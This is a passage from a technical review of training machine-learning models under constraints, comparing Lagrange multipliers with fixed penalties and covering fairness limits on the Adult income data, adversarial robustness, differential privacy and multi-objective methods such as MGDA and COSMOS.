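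| Run | Penalty weight | Active share | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| Upper end | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| Bisection 1 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| Bisection 2 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| Bisection 3 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| Bisection 4 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| Bisection 5 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

The search took seven training runs, five of them bisection steps, where a constrained method needs one. The last model is half a percentage point over the 50% limit, and counts as a success only because Ramirez and colleagues accepted anything within one point. Three of the other runs had already met the limit. Ramirez and colleagues say removing too many weights harms performance, but the accuracies in the table barely differ, and the smallest model is as accurate as the largest. On a task this easy, a developer could have stopped after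 the second run.

A larger network gives better evidence that it is hard to hit a target by adjusting a penalty weight. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022), Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues trained an 18-layer image classifier in the same way. More than 80% of the network stayed active as the penalty weight varied over several orders of magnitude, but a slightly larger penalty weight cut the share to below 40%. The constrained method consistently reached the share they asked for. The front may really have a bulge here, since the number of active weights is a property of the parameters and the proof by Chamon and colleagues does not apply to it.

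Ramirez and colleagues also compared the two methods on a task where meeting the constraint lowers accuracy. The data are 400 points in two classes that a simple linear classifier can separate almost perfectly. The constraint is that the average predicted probability of class 0 must be at least 70%, even though only half of the points belong to that class. They tried each of 20 numbers from 0 to 100 both as a fixed penalty weight and as the step size for a multiplier.

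None of the 20 penalty weights brought the average probability within a percentage point of the 70% target. Weights up to 1 left it between 50% and 54%, and weights of 2.15 or more pushed it to at least 75%. With a multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes brought it within a tenth of a point of the target. The other five were the smallest, including zero, and moved the multiplier too slowly to reach the target in 10,000 steps. The constrained models were 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalised model closest to the target.

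In the successful runs, the multiplier settled at about 1.83, so a fixed weight of 1.83 would probably have worked too. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might find a fixed weight that works. The experiment shows that a step size is much easier to choose than a penalty weight, because a wide range of step sizes leads to the same model.

The task also shows that a classifier can meet a limit on a surrogate, here average probability, without meeting it in its decisions. A classifier with 84% accuracy on two equal classes can assign at most about 66% of the points to class 0, so it meets the 70% limit on average probability even though its decisions fall short of it. An earlier version of the experiment put the limit on the decisions themselves. With each of the same 15 step sizes, the share of points assigned to class 0 came within a quarter of a percentage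 point of 70%, at about 80% accuracy, the highest this limit allows.

Multipliers add little to each run's time. Over five runs of each kind, the median time rose from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds on the probability task (5.2%) and from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes on the digit network (1.6%). Both differences are about the size of the ordinary variation between runs. The number of runs affects the total time far more, since at these speeds the seven-run search takes about 57 minutes and one constrained run takes about eight.

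Both experiments used Cooper, a free library for PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks. The developer writes a function that returns the task loss and the amount by which the model exceeds each limit, then chooses one optimiser for the model and another for the multipliers (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025, *Cooper*). The library does the rest. It includes the augmented Lagrangian, PI updates and separate surrogates for limits that have no useful gradient. The position paper's three authors all helped to write Cooper, so they have some stake in the method, although anyone can use the library to check their results.

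### When a penalty is good enough

Fixed penalties are appealing largely because they are simple. They need only one loss and a familiar optimiser, and after some tuning they often give an acceptable model. Ramirez and colleagues accept this, but reply that multipliers keep most of the same training code, and that an acceptable trade-off can still fail to meet a requirement.

They also accept that many aims are preferences. A hospital might like its model to be somewhat easier to explain, but it has no specific number to use in a constraint, and any limit it chose would separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones arbitrarily. For aims like this, they recommend penalties, or methods that treat the aim as one objective among several.

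Their remaining argument is about accountability. A lender that raises its limit from 5 points to 8 has visibly relaxed a requirement. Lowering a penalty weight from 0.3 to 0.2 may have the same effect, but it looks like routine tuning. This argument supports stating a limit more than it supports training with multipliers, because a lender could publish a limit of 5 points, train with penalties until a model met it, and be just as accountable.

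Multipliers have practical problems of their own. Deep learning programs estimate each violation from a small batch, so the multiplier follows a noisy signal and may never settle. It also accumulates past violations, so it can keep pushing a model away from the limit long after the model has met it. To prevent this in their sparsity work, Gallego-Posada and colleagues reset a multiplier to zero as soon as the model met its limit, and found that oscillations settled quickly. Damping with a PI controller also helps, but adds another setting to tune. Ramirez and colleagues admit that constrained methods do not yet work out of the box as ordinary optimisers do.

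A multiplier that never stops growing is often a useful sign that no model that training can reach will meet the limit. With a fixed penalty, the same problem looks like a badly chosen weight, so the developer may keep searching for a better one.

Developers already use multipliers on larger problems. Later sections cover two examples, fairness limits that must hold under attack and the limit on harmful replies in Safe RLHF.

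### Whether the limit holds on new data

A model can meet a limit on its training data and miss it on new applicants. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties do not remove this difficulty either. Classical results in learning theory support them. Given enough data, a model's average loss on new examples will be close to its average loss in training. But Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) point out in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* that, with a fixed penalty, this guarantee covers only the weighted sum of the task loss and the penalty. For example, the sum could stay at 0.30 while the task's part falls from 0.20 in training to 0.10 on new data and the unfairness part doubles from 0.10 to 0.20.

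Chamon and Ribeiro therefore define a stricter standard. Given enough examples, a method must, with high probability, return a model that exceeds each limit by no more than a small tolerance on new data. The model's loss must also be within a small tolerance of the lowest loss that any model meeting the limits can achieve.

They also stated a theorem that, whenever ordinary learning is possible, one can reach this standard by minimising the training loss subject to the limits as measured on the training data. A counterexample in the later paper by Chamon and colleagues contradicts this theorem. In it, only two models are available, and the better one meets two limits exactly. In any finite sample, chance makes this model appear to break one of the limits by a tiny amount, so the method rejects it and chooses the worse model, whose loss is twice as high. More data does not help, because even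 the smallest apparent violation rules out the better model.

Multipliers are less strict, since a tiny violation adds only a tiny penalty. Chamon and colleagues prove that, with the best multipliers for the training data, at least one of the models that minimise the Lagrangian will very probably meet or nearly meet every limit on new data. The possible excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training examples that the limit concerns. For a fairness limit, N is the size of the group, so the limits that protect small minorities are the least certain to hold. The possible excess for a group of 100 people is ten times as large as for a group of 10,000.

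The loss is also close to the best possible, with an error that depends on how rich the class of models is and how strict the limits are. *AL-CoLe* (2025) uses an augmented Lagrangian and shows that this error is avoidable. The guarantee of Chamon and colleagues assumes that some model can meet every limit with some margin, and that training finds the right minimum for the given multipliers. Nobody can be sure that the second condition holds for a deep network.

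As a practical remedy, Cotter and colleagues split the training data in half, fit the model's parameters on one half and update the multipliers on the other. A network with millions of parameters can fit quirks of its training data, including ones that make it look fair, while a handful of multipliers has much less freedom to do so. For two idealised versions of the method, Cotter and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between constraint violations on the second half and on new data. The bound does not depend on the model's complexity.

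They tested a simpler version on four tasks. Three tasks constrained differences between groups, and the fourth mainly constrained the share of true matches found. The table gives the largest constraint violation on new data and the error rate, averaged over 100 runs. "Shared" means the parameters and the multipliers both used all the training data, and "split" means each used a separate half.

| Task | Violation, shared | Violation, split | Error, shared | Error, split |
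|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting high-crime communities | 2.2 points | none | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Matching business listings | 7.3 points | 7.2 points | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Predicting income above $50,000 | 1.1 points | 0.5 points | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Predicting reoffending | 3.8 points | 0.4 points | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Without any constraints, the violations ranged from 4.6 points for reoffending to 30 points for crime, and even the shared version removed most of the violation on every task except reoffending. Splitting the data brought the models closer to their limits on every task except business listings, where it made almost no difference. On the other three tasks it lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.6 points, presumably in part because the parameters are trained on only half as much data. Individual runs can still break the limit when the average violation is zero, so a lender would need to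 test the particular model it plans to use.

The finished classifier in these experiments is a random mixture of several models saved during training, and the mixture as a whole comes close to the limits. This randomness complicates lending, because two applicants with identical records could get different decisions by chance.

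## An income classifier trained for robustness under a fairness limit

A model that meets a fairness limit on unaltered records can violate it when someone alters them. Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, warn that a seemingly fair model can treat groups very differently after changes to the records that are too small to notice. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, train a classifier on altered inputs, as in ordinary adversarial training, and use a multiplier to limit the gap between groups on those inputs.

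### The data, the models and the attack

The data come from UCI's *Adult* (1996), a public set of 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. Rivas and Frank dropped incomplete records, which left 45,222. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A positive decision is a prediction of high income, and the people who merit one are those who earn that much. The study's results imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000.

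Rivas and Frank trained logistic regression models, which convert a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and small neural networks with one hidden layer of 64 units. Neither kind receives the person's sex as an input. Rivas and Frank use it to calculate the gap during training and to audit the finished model. A lender could therefore use such a model without asking for an applicant's sex, which it would need to set a separate threshold for each group. The model may still infer sex from other fields, such as family relationship, whose values include husband and wife.

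The attacker can change six numbers in each record: age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses, weekly working hours and a census sampling weight. The other seven fields, such as occupation, stay fixed. Rivas and Frank tested every model at attack strengths of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, measured in standard deviations. If the standard deviation of working hours were 12, the strongest attack could add or remove up to 3.6 hours a week. Some of these changes are unrealistic, because the attack can alter someone's years of education without altering their listed qualification, and no loan applicant could change a census weight.

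They repeated everything with three random seeds, each with its own starting parameters and split of the records into training, validation and test sets. The results below are test-set averages over the three seeds.

The main measure of performance is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of high earners and the share of low earners that the model classifies correctly. The data contain about three low earners for every high earner, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). A model that predicted a low income for everyone would therefore be about 75% accurate, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than random guessing.

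### One epoch of training

An epoch is one pass through the training records. Write q for the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities, b for the limit, λ for the multiplier and k for a penalty coefficient. The program minimises:

loss on altered records + λ × (q² − b) + (k/2) × max(0, q² − b)²

This is close to the augmented Lagrangian described earlier. An epoch proceeds as follows:

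1. Draw a batch of 32 records and alter each one in ten small steps that raise the current model's loss.
2. Calculate the loss and q on the altered records.
3. Take one training step on the formula above, then return to step 1 until the epoch ends.
4. Alter the whole training set again, using the current model, and measure q² − b on it.
5. Add the result to λ, or set λ to zero if the sum is negative.
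6. Double k if the model still breaks the limit and the excess is more than a quarter of the previous epoch's.

The limit b applies to a squared gap, so a value of 0.015 allows q to reach √0.015, which is about 0.12, or 12 percentage points. Rivas and Frank tried five limits from 0.005 to 0.025, which allow gaps of about 7 to 16 points.

Squaring also makes λ grow very slowly. If the average probabilities differ by 20 points, q² is 0.04, which exceeds a limit of 0.015 by only 0.025. Ten epochs at that level would raise λ from zero to 0.25, while k, which starts at 1, could reach several hundred by doubling. Most of the pressure on a model that keeps exceeding its limit therefore comes from the squared penalty rather than from the multiplier λ.

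Training lasts at most 40 epochs. Among the versions that met the fairness limit on altered validation records, the program keeps the one with the lowest loss on those records. All 30 fairness-limited runs (two models, three seeds and five limits) produced a version that met the limit.

Making new alterations for every batch matters. To check this, Rivas and Frank trained models on the original records plus a fixed set of altered copies, which they made by attacking an ordinary model. These models learned to resist attacks on the ordinary model rather than on themselves, and under the strongest attack their balanced accuracy was 30% for logistic regression and 4% for the network, far worse than guessing.

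### Accuracy and parity under attack

The table gives balanced accuracy and the demographic parity gap, in points, on unaltered records and under the strongest attack. The fairness-limited models use the middle limit, 0.015. Rivas and Frank chose it as an illustration and do not claim it is the best.

| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Balanced accuracy, attack | Parity gap, no attack | Parity gap, attack |
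|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 19.0 | 23.9 |
| Logistic regression | Adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Logistic regression | Adversarial, with limit | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Network | Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| Network | Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 |
| Network | Adversarial, with limit | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 | 9.6 |

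The attack is designed only to cause errors, but it also widens the ordinary models' parity gap by about 5 points. Adversarial training cuts this widening to less than one point. However, it barely reduces the original gap, which falls from 19.0 to 18.5 points for logistic regression and from 18.6 to 18.3 for the network. This is to be expected, since adversarial training rewards predictions that stay the same under attack, and such predictions can still be unequal between groups.

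The fairness limit roughly halves the gap. Under attack, it lowers balanced accuracy by 4.6 points for logistic regression and 3.1 points for the network, compared with adversarial training alone. Both models still do better than ordinary ones under attack, by 3.2 and 8.3 points. On unaltered records they do worse than ordinary ones, by 7.3 and 4.0 points, so a lender that rarely sees manipulated applications would lose accuracy for little benefit.

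Adversarial training made one fairness measure worse. For logistic regression on unaltered records, the equal opportunity gap grew from 12 to 17 points because the share of high-earning women that the model identified fell from 49% to 40%, while the share for men fell only from 62% to 58%. The parity gap does not show this change. Cresswell warns that adversarial training can widen disparities and cites evidence that fairness methods can make models easier to attack. The fairness limit did not make these models easier to attack. With it, the strongest attack overturned 1.9% of previously correct predictions for logistic regression and 3.0% for the network, compared with 2.4% and 3.3% without it.

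The training attack was weaker than its nominal radius of 0.3 suggests, because ten steps of 0.01 from the original record can move a number by at most 0.1. The test attack can move it by the full 0.3. The models withstood changes three times as large as any they had trained on, which is encouraging. But a full-strength training attack might have made them more robust and less accurate on ordinary records, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy a model must lose to be robust at 0.3.

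Two comparisons are also missing, as Rivas and Frank acknowledge. They did not train any models with a fixed fairness penalty, so the results cannot show that an adjustable one works better. They also did not apply the fairness limit to training on unaltered records. The fairness-limited models' gap hardly changed under attack, but without the second comparison nobody can tell how much of that stability comes from adversarial training and how much from the limit. The warning from Chai and colleagues suggests that a limit alone would not be enough, but this needs testing on the same data.

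### The price of a tighter limit

The next table covers all five limits under the strongest attack. In each pair, the first value is for logistic regression and the second is for the network. A positive equal opportunity gap means the model identifies a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women.

| Limit | Allowed gap in average probability | Parity gap | Balanced accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
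|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 15.8 | 15.4 / 14.8 | 70.7% / 73.1% | +9.8 / +1.8 |
| 0.020 | 14.1 | 11.9 / 12.2 | 69.2% / 72.1% | +3.0 / −3.3 |
| 0.015 | 12.2 | 9.2 / 9.6 | 67.3% / 71.1% | −2.7 / −9.8 |
| 0.010 | 10.0 | 6.3 / 7.3 | 65.3% / 69.9% | −8.1 / −14.3 |
| 0.005 | 7.1 | 0.3 / 2.9 | 59.0% / 67.0% | −19.9 / −22.5 |

The tightest limit nearly closes logistic regression's parity gap, but balanced accuracy falls to 59.0%. That is 13 points lower than with adversarial training and no limit, and 5 points lower than the ordinary model, which had no protection. The network loses about 7 points but still scores higher than the ordinary network.

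Much of this loss probably comes from the fixed threshold of 0.5. Rivas and Frank also measured how often a model scores a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. Under the strongest attack, the tightest limit lowers this rate from 85.7% to 84.0% for logistic regression and from 87.0% to 85.3% for the network. The models still rank people almost as well, but many high earners apparently now score below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would probably recover much of the lost balanced accuracy. It would also change the parity gap, so the developer would have to measure the gap again.

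### A limit on scores is not a limit on decisions

The program limits the gap in average probabilities, which is a surrogate for the parity gap between decisions. The limit doesn't guarantee a small parity gap, although in every row of the table the parity gap is smaller than the gap the limit allows. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that the gap between decisions can be almost 100 points while the gap in average probabilities is almost zero, as when every man scores 0.51 and every woman 0.49. The reverse can also happen, on a smaller scale. If every man scores 0.95 and every woman 0.55, the averages differ by 40 points even though the decisions are the same.

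The ratio of the parity gap to the allowed gap also varies. For logistic regression, it is 97% at the loosest limit and about 4% at the tightest. A lender that needs a parity gap of at most 5 points therefore cannot calculate which limit to set and would have to train several models to find out, which is the kind of search that constraints are supposed to make unnecessary.

Surrogates can fail much more badly than this. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, studied limits on raw scores, which have no upper or lower bound. With a flexible classifier trained on 1,000 records from the Adult data, tightening the limit had almost no effect on the actual gap. The classifier could meet the limit by giving a few people extreme scores, which shifts the average a lot but changes few decisions. Rivas and Frank use probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1, so extreme scores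 can distort the average less. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* goes further and passes each probability through a steep S-shaped curve centred on the threshold, so that most scores count as nearly 0 or nearly 1. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) uses closer approximations as constraints and derives a bound on the actual parity gap in the training data.

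A simpler improvement would have been to update λ with the true gap between decisions, as Cotter and colleagues did. The program could also have used the true gap to choose which version of the model to keep.

### Why the equal opportunity gap changes sign

Without a fairness limit, the adversarially trained models favour high-earning men under the strongest attack, by 16.1 points for logistic regression and 9.9 for the network. At the tightest limit, they favour high-earning women by about 20 points. The limit at which the advantage shifts from men to women is uncertain. At 0.015, for example, one of the three logistic regression models still favours men.

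In all 24 combinations of model, seed and attack strength, men have the advantage with no fairness limit and women have it at the tightest limit. Rivas and Frank report that the advantage changes sign within the five limits in 18 of the combinations. Their averages and standard deviations imply that in the other six, the network had already stopped favouring men at the loosest limit.

A little algebra explains why. For group 0 (men) and group 1 (women), let r be the share of the group that merits a positive decision. Let T be the rate of positive decisions among those people, and F the rate among everyone else. The group's overall rate of positive decisions is then

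P = r × T + (1 − r) × F

Subtract the women's rate from the men's, then add and subtract r₀T₁ + (1 − r₀)F₁. Collecting terms gives the identity that Rivas and Frank use:

P₀ − P₁ = r₀(T₀ − T₁) + (1 − r₀)(F₀ − F₁) + (r₀ − r₁)(T₁ − F₁)

The left side is the signed parity gap. On the right, T₀ − T₁ is the equal opportunity gap, F₀ − F₁ is the difference in false positives, and r₀ − r₁ is the difference in base rates, the share of high earners in each group.

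These parts can cancel, so the parity gap can be zero even when the equal opportunity gap is large. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 in each group deserve approval. A model approves 40 people in each group, all of them deserving in group 0 and all undeserving in group 1. Both approval rates are 40%, so the parity gap is zero, but the equal opportunity gap is 80 points. In the identity, the two parts are 0.5 × 80 and 0.5 × (−80). Rivas and Frank prove that with a parity gap of zero, the equal opportunity gap can take any value from −100 to +100 points.

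Unlike that example, the Adult data have unequal base rates. The table below applies the identity to the study's average group rates on unaltered records, with rounded results in points.

| Part of the parity gap | Logistic regression, no limit | Logistic regression, limit 0.015 | Network, no limit | Network, limit 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity gap | 5.4 | −0.9 | 2.7 | −2.7 |
| Difference in false positives | 5.4 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
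| Difference in base rates | 7.6 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| Total | 18.5 | 9.1 | 18.3 | 10.0 |

The part due to base rates does not shrink as the limit tightens. It is the 20-point difference in base rates multiplied by T₁ − F₁, which measures how well the model separates high-earning women from other women. It reaches zero only if the model cannot tell these two groups apart. To close the parity gap, the other two parts must therefore add up to a negative number, so women must have a higher true positive rate than men, a higher false positive rate, or both. The network's change of sign comes earlier because it identifies high-earning women better than logistic regression does, which leaves more to offset.

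Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that if two groups have different base rates, a classifier can give them the same approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate only if it does no better than chance.

A classifier can limit the parity gap without widening the equal opportunity gap. In an invented example from Bargh and colleagues, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers would repay a mortgage on time. One classifier selects 30% of each group and 70% of the good borrowers in each, so both gaps are zero. But among people who would not repay on time, it selects 10% of the experienced workers and 26% of the young ones, and these false positives are loans that people will struggle to repay. Rivas and Frank could similarly have added a second limit, on the equal opportunity gap, but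 the whole difference in base rates would then have shown up in the false positives.

The parity gap shrank mostly because fewer men received positive decisions. On unaltered records, the limit of 0.015 cut logistic regression's rate of positive decisions for men from 24.9% to 16.5% and raised the rate for women from 6.4% to 7.3%. The drop in the men's rate accounted for about 90% of the narrowing, compared with 78% for the network. A lender that wanted to approve more creditworthy women would find that this model meets its limit mostly by turning down more men.

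## An image classifier trained for accuracy, privacy, fairness and robustness together

Rivas and Frank made their income classifiers robust and limited the gap between groups, but did not stop the models from memorising people's records. Rizk (2024) added differential privacy when training an image classifier for a master's thesis at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, *Towards a Holistic Framework for Machine Learning Trustworthiness*. The thesis compares five ways of handling accuracy, privacy, fairness and robustness together. Two of them use real-time balancing, which resets the weights on the objectives during training. Rizk sets the new weights from the current gradients.

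### Four objectives on coloured digits

Rizk used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each coloured red or green. It has 50,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, and the proportions of red and green differ across the three sets. The classifier predicts the digit, and the colour represents a person's group. The network is a LeNet, a small, early design for reading digits, with about 430,000 parameters.

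The ordinary classification loss trains the network for accuracy. For robustness, the program alters each image in ten steps of 0.01 per pixel, up to a total of 0.1, and adds one of two losses. The first is the classification loss on the altered image, as in the adversarial training described earlier. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the image is altered. A barely trained network has a low divergence because it gives nearly the same useless answer to every image, so this loss makes sense only alongside one for accuracy.

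The fairness term extends the demographic parity gap to ten classes. For each digit, the program computes the difference between the share of red images and the share of green images that the network assigns to that digit. The fairness loss is the largest of these ten differences.

Rizk protected privacy by clipping each gradient to a length of 1.2 and adding noise with a multiplier of about 0.79, rather than with a separate loss term. This gives a privacy budget ε of 2 after 20 epochs, with δ = 0.00001. Ignoring δ, adding or removing one training image can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely.

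Rizk also tried dropping the ordinary accuracy loss, since a network that classifies altered images correctly should also classify unaltered ones correctly. The resulting models covered the trade-off between accuracy and robustness poorly, so Rizk recommends keeping both losses.

### The multiple-gradient descent algorithm

A weighted sum with fixed weights can lower one loss while raising another. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses new weights at every step to prevent this. Jean-Antoine Désidéri published it in 2012, and Sener and Koltun applied it to deep networks in 2018. It works as follows:

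1. Compute one gradient for each objective.
2. Among all weighted averages of these gradients, with weights that add up to 1 and are never negative, find the shortest vector.
3. Move the parameters a little in the opposite direction.
4. Repeat with new gradients, and stop when the shortest vector is zero.

Suppose a network has two parameters and two losses, with gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1). If the first gradient has weight a and the second has weight 1 − a, their weighted average is (3a − 1, 1 − a), and its squared length is 10a² − 8a + 2. This is smallest at a = 0.4, so MGDA uses weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and gets the vector (0.2, 0.6).

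Multiplying the vector by a loss's gradient, entry by entry, and adding the results gives the rate at which a small step lowers that loss. The rate is 2 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.4 for the first loss and −1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.4 for the second. With a step size of 0.01, both losses fall by about 0.004.

The plain average of the two gradients is (0.5, 0.5), and the same calculation gives 1 and 0. The first loss falls by about 0.01, and the second does not change to first order. The plain average lowers the total faster (0.010 against 0.008), but only the first objective improves.

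If the shortest vector is not zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers every loss, though not always by the same amount. With gradients (1, 0) and (3, 1), the shortest vector is (1, 0), so the second loss gets a weight of zero but still falls three times as fast as the first. A large gradient may only reflect the units of its loss, so Sener and Koltun's program rescales the gradients first, as Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) explain in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*.

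The shortest vector is zero when the gradients can cancel each other. For example, (1, 0) and (−2, 0) cancel with weights of two thirds and one third. No direction then reduces both losses to first order, and the model is Pareto-stationary. Pareto-optimal models are Pareto-stationary, but worse models can be too, just as a point with zero gradient in ordinary training may not be the minimum. Kurin and colleagues point out that MGDA can therefore stop where ordinary training on the sum of the losses would continue.

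MGDA also doesn't account for the developer's priorities. When Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) started it from several points in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, it always ended at about the same trade-off. Rizk therefore used two later methods that accept a preference vector, a list of positive numbers representing how much each objective matters. Pareto MTL divides the possible trade-offs into regions, one around each preference vector, and trains a model for each region. Exact Pareto optimal search (EPO) follows the vector more closely, and may let a loss rise temporarily to do so.

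### One network for many preferences

Pareto MTL and EPO need a new model for every preference vector, and so does a weighted sum. Pareto-front learning instead trains one network that accepts the preference vector as an input. Rizk used a version called COSMOS, which trains as follows:

1. Draw a random preference vector from a Dirichlet distribution, as Steinle did to rank finished models.
2. Give the network the image together with the vector, which takes the form of extra image channels.
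3. Compute the losses and add them up, using the vector as the weights.
4. Subtract a term that is larger when the losses are in proportion to the vector, which spreads the trade-offs out.
5. Take an ordinary training step.

After training, a user can enter different vectors with the same image and see how the answer changes. This would let a hospital explore the trade-offs before choosing one. But one set of parameters has to learn all the trade-offs. Rizk expected this to be difficult and trained two COSMOS networks with different settings.

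### What private training complicates

In ordinary private training, clipping and noise protect the one gradient used at each step. Any other gradient or metric computed from private images and used to guide training also needs protection.

Robustness training is easy to combine with clipping because each altered image comes from a single original. The program can combine the two losses before clipping, and each person still contributes one clipped gradient. The fairness gap depends on many people, so Rizk treated 512 of the training images as public and computed the gap only on those. A hospital using this approach would need real records that it could use without privacy protection and that resembled its other patients' records.

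Gradient balancing is harder to protect because it needs a separate gradient for each objective. Rizk clipped each gradient, added noise and computed the objectives' weights from the noisy versions. Computing the weights this way uses no further privacy budget, but the extra gradients do. Two gradients with the same noise reveal as much as one gradient with about 30% less noise. Rizk used the same noise multiplier throughout and reports an ε of 2 for every method. This looks too low for EPO, which needs two gradients from the private images, one for accuracy and one for robustness.

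Training many models uses more of the privacy budget too. If a hospital published ten models with different trade-offs, each trained on the same patients with an ε of 2, the simplest accounting would give a total ε of 20. Pareto-front learning has an advantage here because a single training run covers every preference.

### Results on the coloured digits

Rizk compared Pareto MTL, EPO and COSMOS with two fixed-weight methods, plain regularisation and linear scalarisation. Plain regularisation gives the accuracy loss a weight of 1 and the robustness and fairness losses weights between 0.5 and 5. Linear scalarisation uses positive weights that add up to 1. The table gives each method's best value on each measure, so the values for one method may come from different models.

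| Method | Models trained | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Parity gap (points) | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regularisation | 10 | 89.5% | 55.1% | 16.7 | 4.84 |
| Linear scalarization | 10 | 92.8% | 61.4% | 8.8 | 5.47 |
| Pareto MTL | 10 | 86.5% | 56.5% | 9.1 | 5.04 |
| EPO | 10 | 91.8% | 59.0% | 16.1 | 5.13 |
| COSMOS | 2 | 89.3% | 57.1% | 9.2 | 5.25 |

Hypervolume is a single score for a whole set of models. Rizk chose a poor result as the reference point, with a loss of 3 on each of accuracy, robustness and fairness. The hypervolume is the volume of all combinations of losses that are better than the reference point and that at least one model matches or beats on all three losses. Rizk treats a high value as a sign of good and varied trade-offs.

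The hypervolume ranking in this table depends almost entirely on the lowest value each method reached for each loss, and hardly at all on the range of trade-offs between the losses. The lowest losses under linear scalarization were 1.546 for accuracy, 1.708 for robustness and 0.088 for fairness. Subtracting each from 3 and multiplying the results gives 5.47, which is the hypervolume in the table. The same calculation comes within 0.1% of the reported value for every method.

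Rizk concludes that multi-objective algorithms generally outperform plain regularisation, and all four have a higher hypervolume. But the best of them, linear scalarization, also uses a fixed penalty and differs from plain regularisation mainly in its choice of weights. Plain regularisation never gave accuracy more than half of the total weight, which may explain some of its poor results. The thesis is therefore better evidence for trying a wide range of weights than for balancing gradients. EPO and Pareto MTL, the two methods that balance gradients, did worse than linear scalarization on every measure in the table. EPO had the lowest divergence between predictions on original and altered images, but a barely trained network can also have low divergence.

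The parity gaps are hard to interpret because Rizk averaged them over batches of validation images. If those batches had 128 images, as in training, and equal numbers of red and green, a classifier that ignored colour would still show a gap of about 10 points by chance. The three lowest gaps may therefore be due to chance rather than unfairness.

Rizk also compared three combinations of objectives, all including privacy, to see which conflict most. The two that included robustness, with either accuracy or fairness as the third objective, had the sharpest trade-offs. Accuracy, fairness and privacy conflicted much less. Rizk notes that this makes sense for coloured digits, because an accurate classifier doesn't need to use colour. In the Adult data, by contrast, men have high incomes more often than women, so narrowing the parity gap reduces accuracy.

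The role of privacy in these trade-offs is less certain. Rizk kept the noise fixed and varied ε only by stopping training earlier. A network from the fifth epoch has a lower ε than one from the twentieth, but it has also learned less, as it would have even without noise. Training to the end at several noise levels would have separated the effect of privacy from the effect of shorter training. Rizk also says that larger datasets, such as faces or chest X-rays, are needed to confirm the findings.

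### Whether tuned weights do just as well

Linear scalarization's win is consistent with two studies from 2022 on multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks. Both found that simpler training matched MGDA and similar methods.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained networks to translate English into French and Chinese. They trained 54 models with fixed weights, using nine weightings with six learning rates each, and compared the best of these with the balancing methods. Every balancing method fell on the same trade-off curve between the two languages as the fixed weights. In most runs the balancing weights barely changed, so the methods behaved much like fixed weights.

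They were also slower, with MGDA cutting training speed from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A network four times as deep, trained with fixed weights, ran at 5.5 steps per second and improved on both languages, so a developer with spare computing power would have done better to train a larger network.

Kurin and colleagues gave every task equal weight and used standard protection against overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. No balancing method consistently did better than this across three image datasets and a set of simulated robot tasks. With 50 robot tasks, one training run took about 15 hours with equal weights and more than a week with MGDA. Kurin and colleagues suggest that balancing methods help mainly by reducing overfitting, partly because methods like MGDA can stop before fully minimising the total loss.

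The two studies disagree about how much the weights matter. On a dataset of street scenes, Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models gave one of the two tasks less than a fifth of the weight, so training with equal weights would not have found them. They also explain why earlier papers had reported gains from new methods. A new method can appear better because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the methods they compared it with. Published error rates for MGDA on one set of celebrity faces range from 8.25% to 10.82%, and in Xin and colleagues' translation experiments, the choice of learning rates to try affected the results six to seven times as much as the random seed.

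These findings may not carry over to trustworthiness. Learning one task often helps with another, whereas fairness and accuracy can conflict directly. Fixed weights also cannot reach the non-convex parts of a front, as in the cosine problem. Searching for good weights can also require training many models, as when Xin and colleagues needed 54 to trace one front. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts that fixed weights often match or beat the alternatives in large experiments, but describes the computation needed to find good ones as a major open problem.

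### Newer results on fairness

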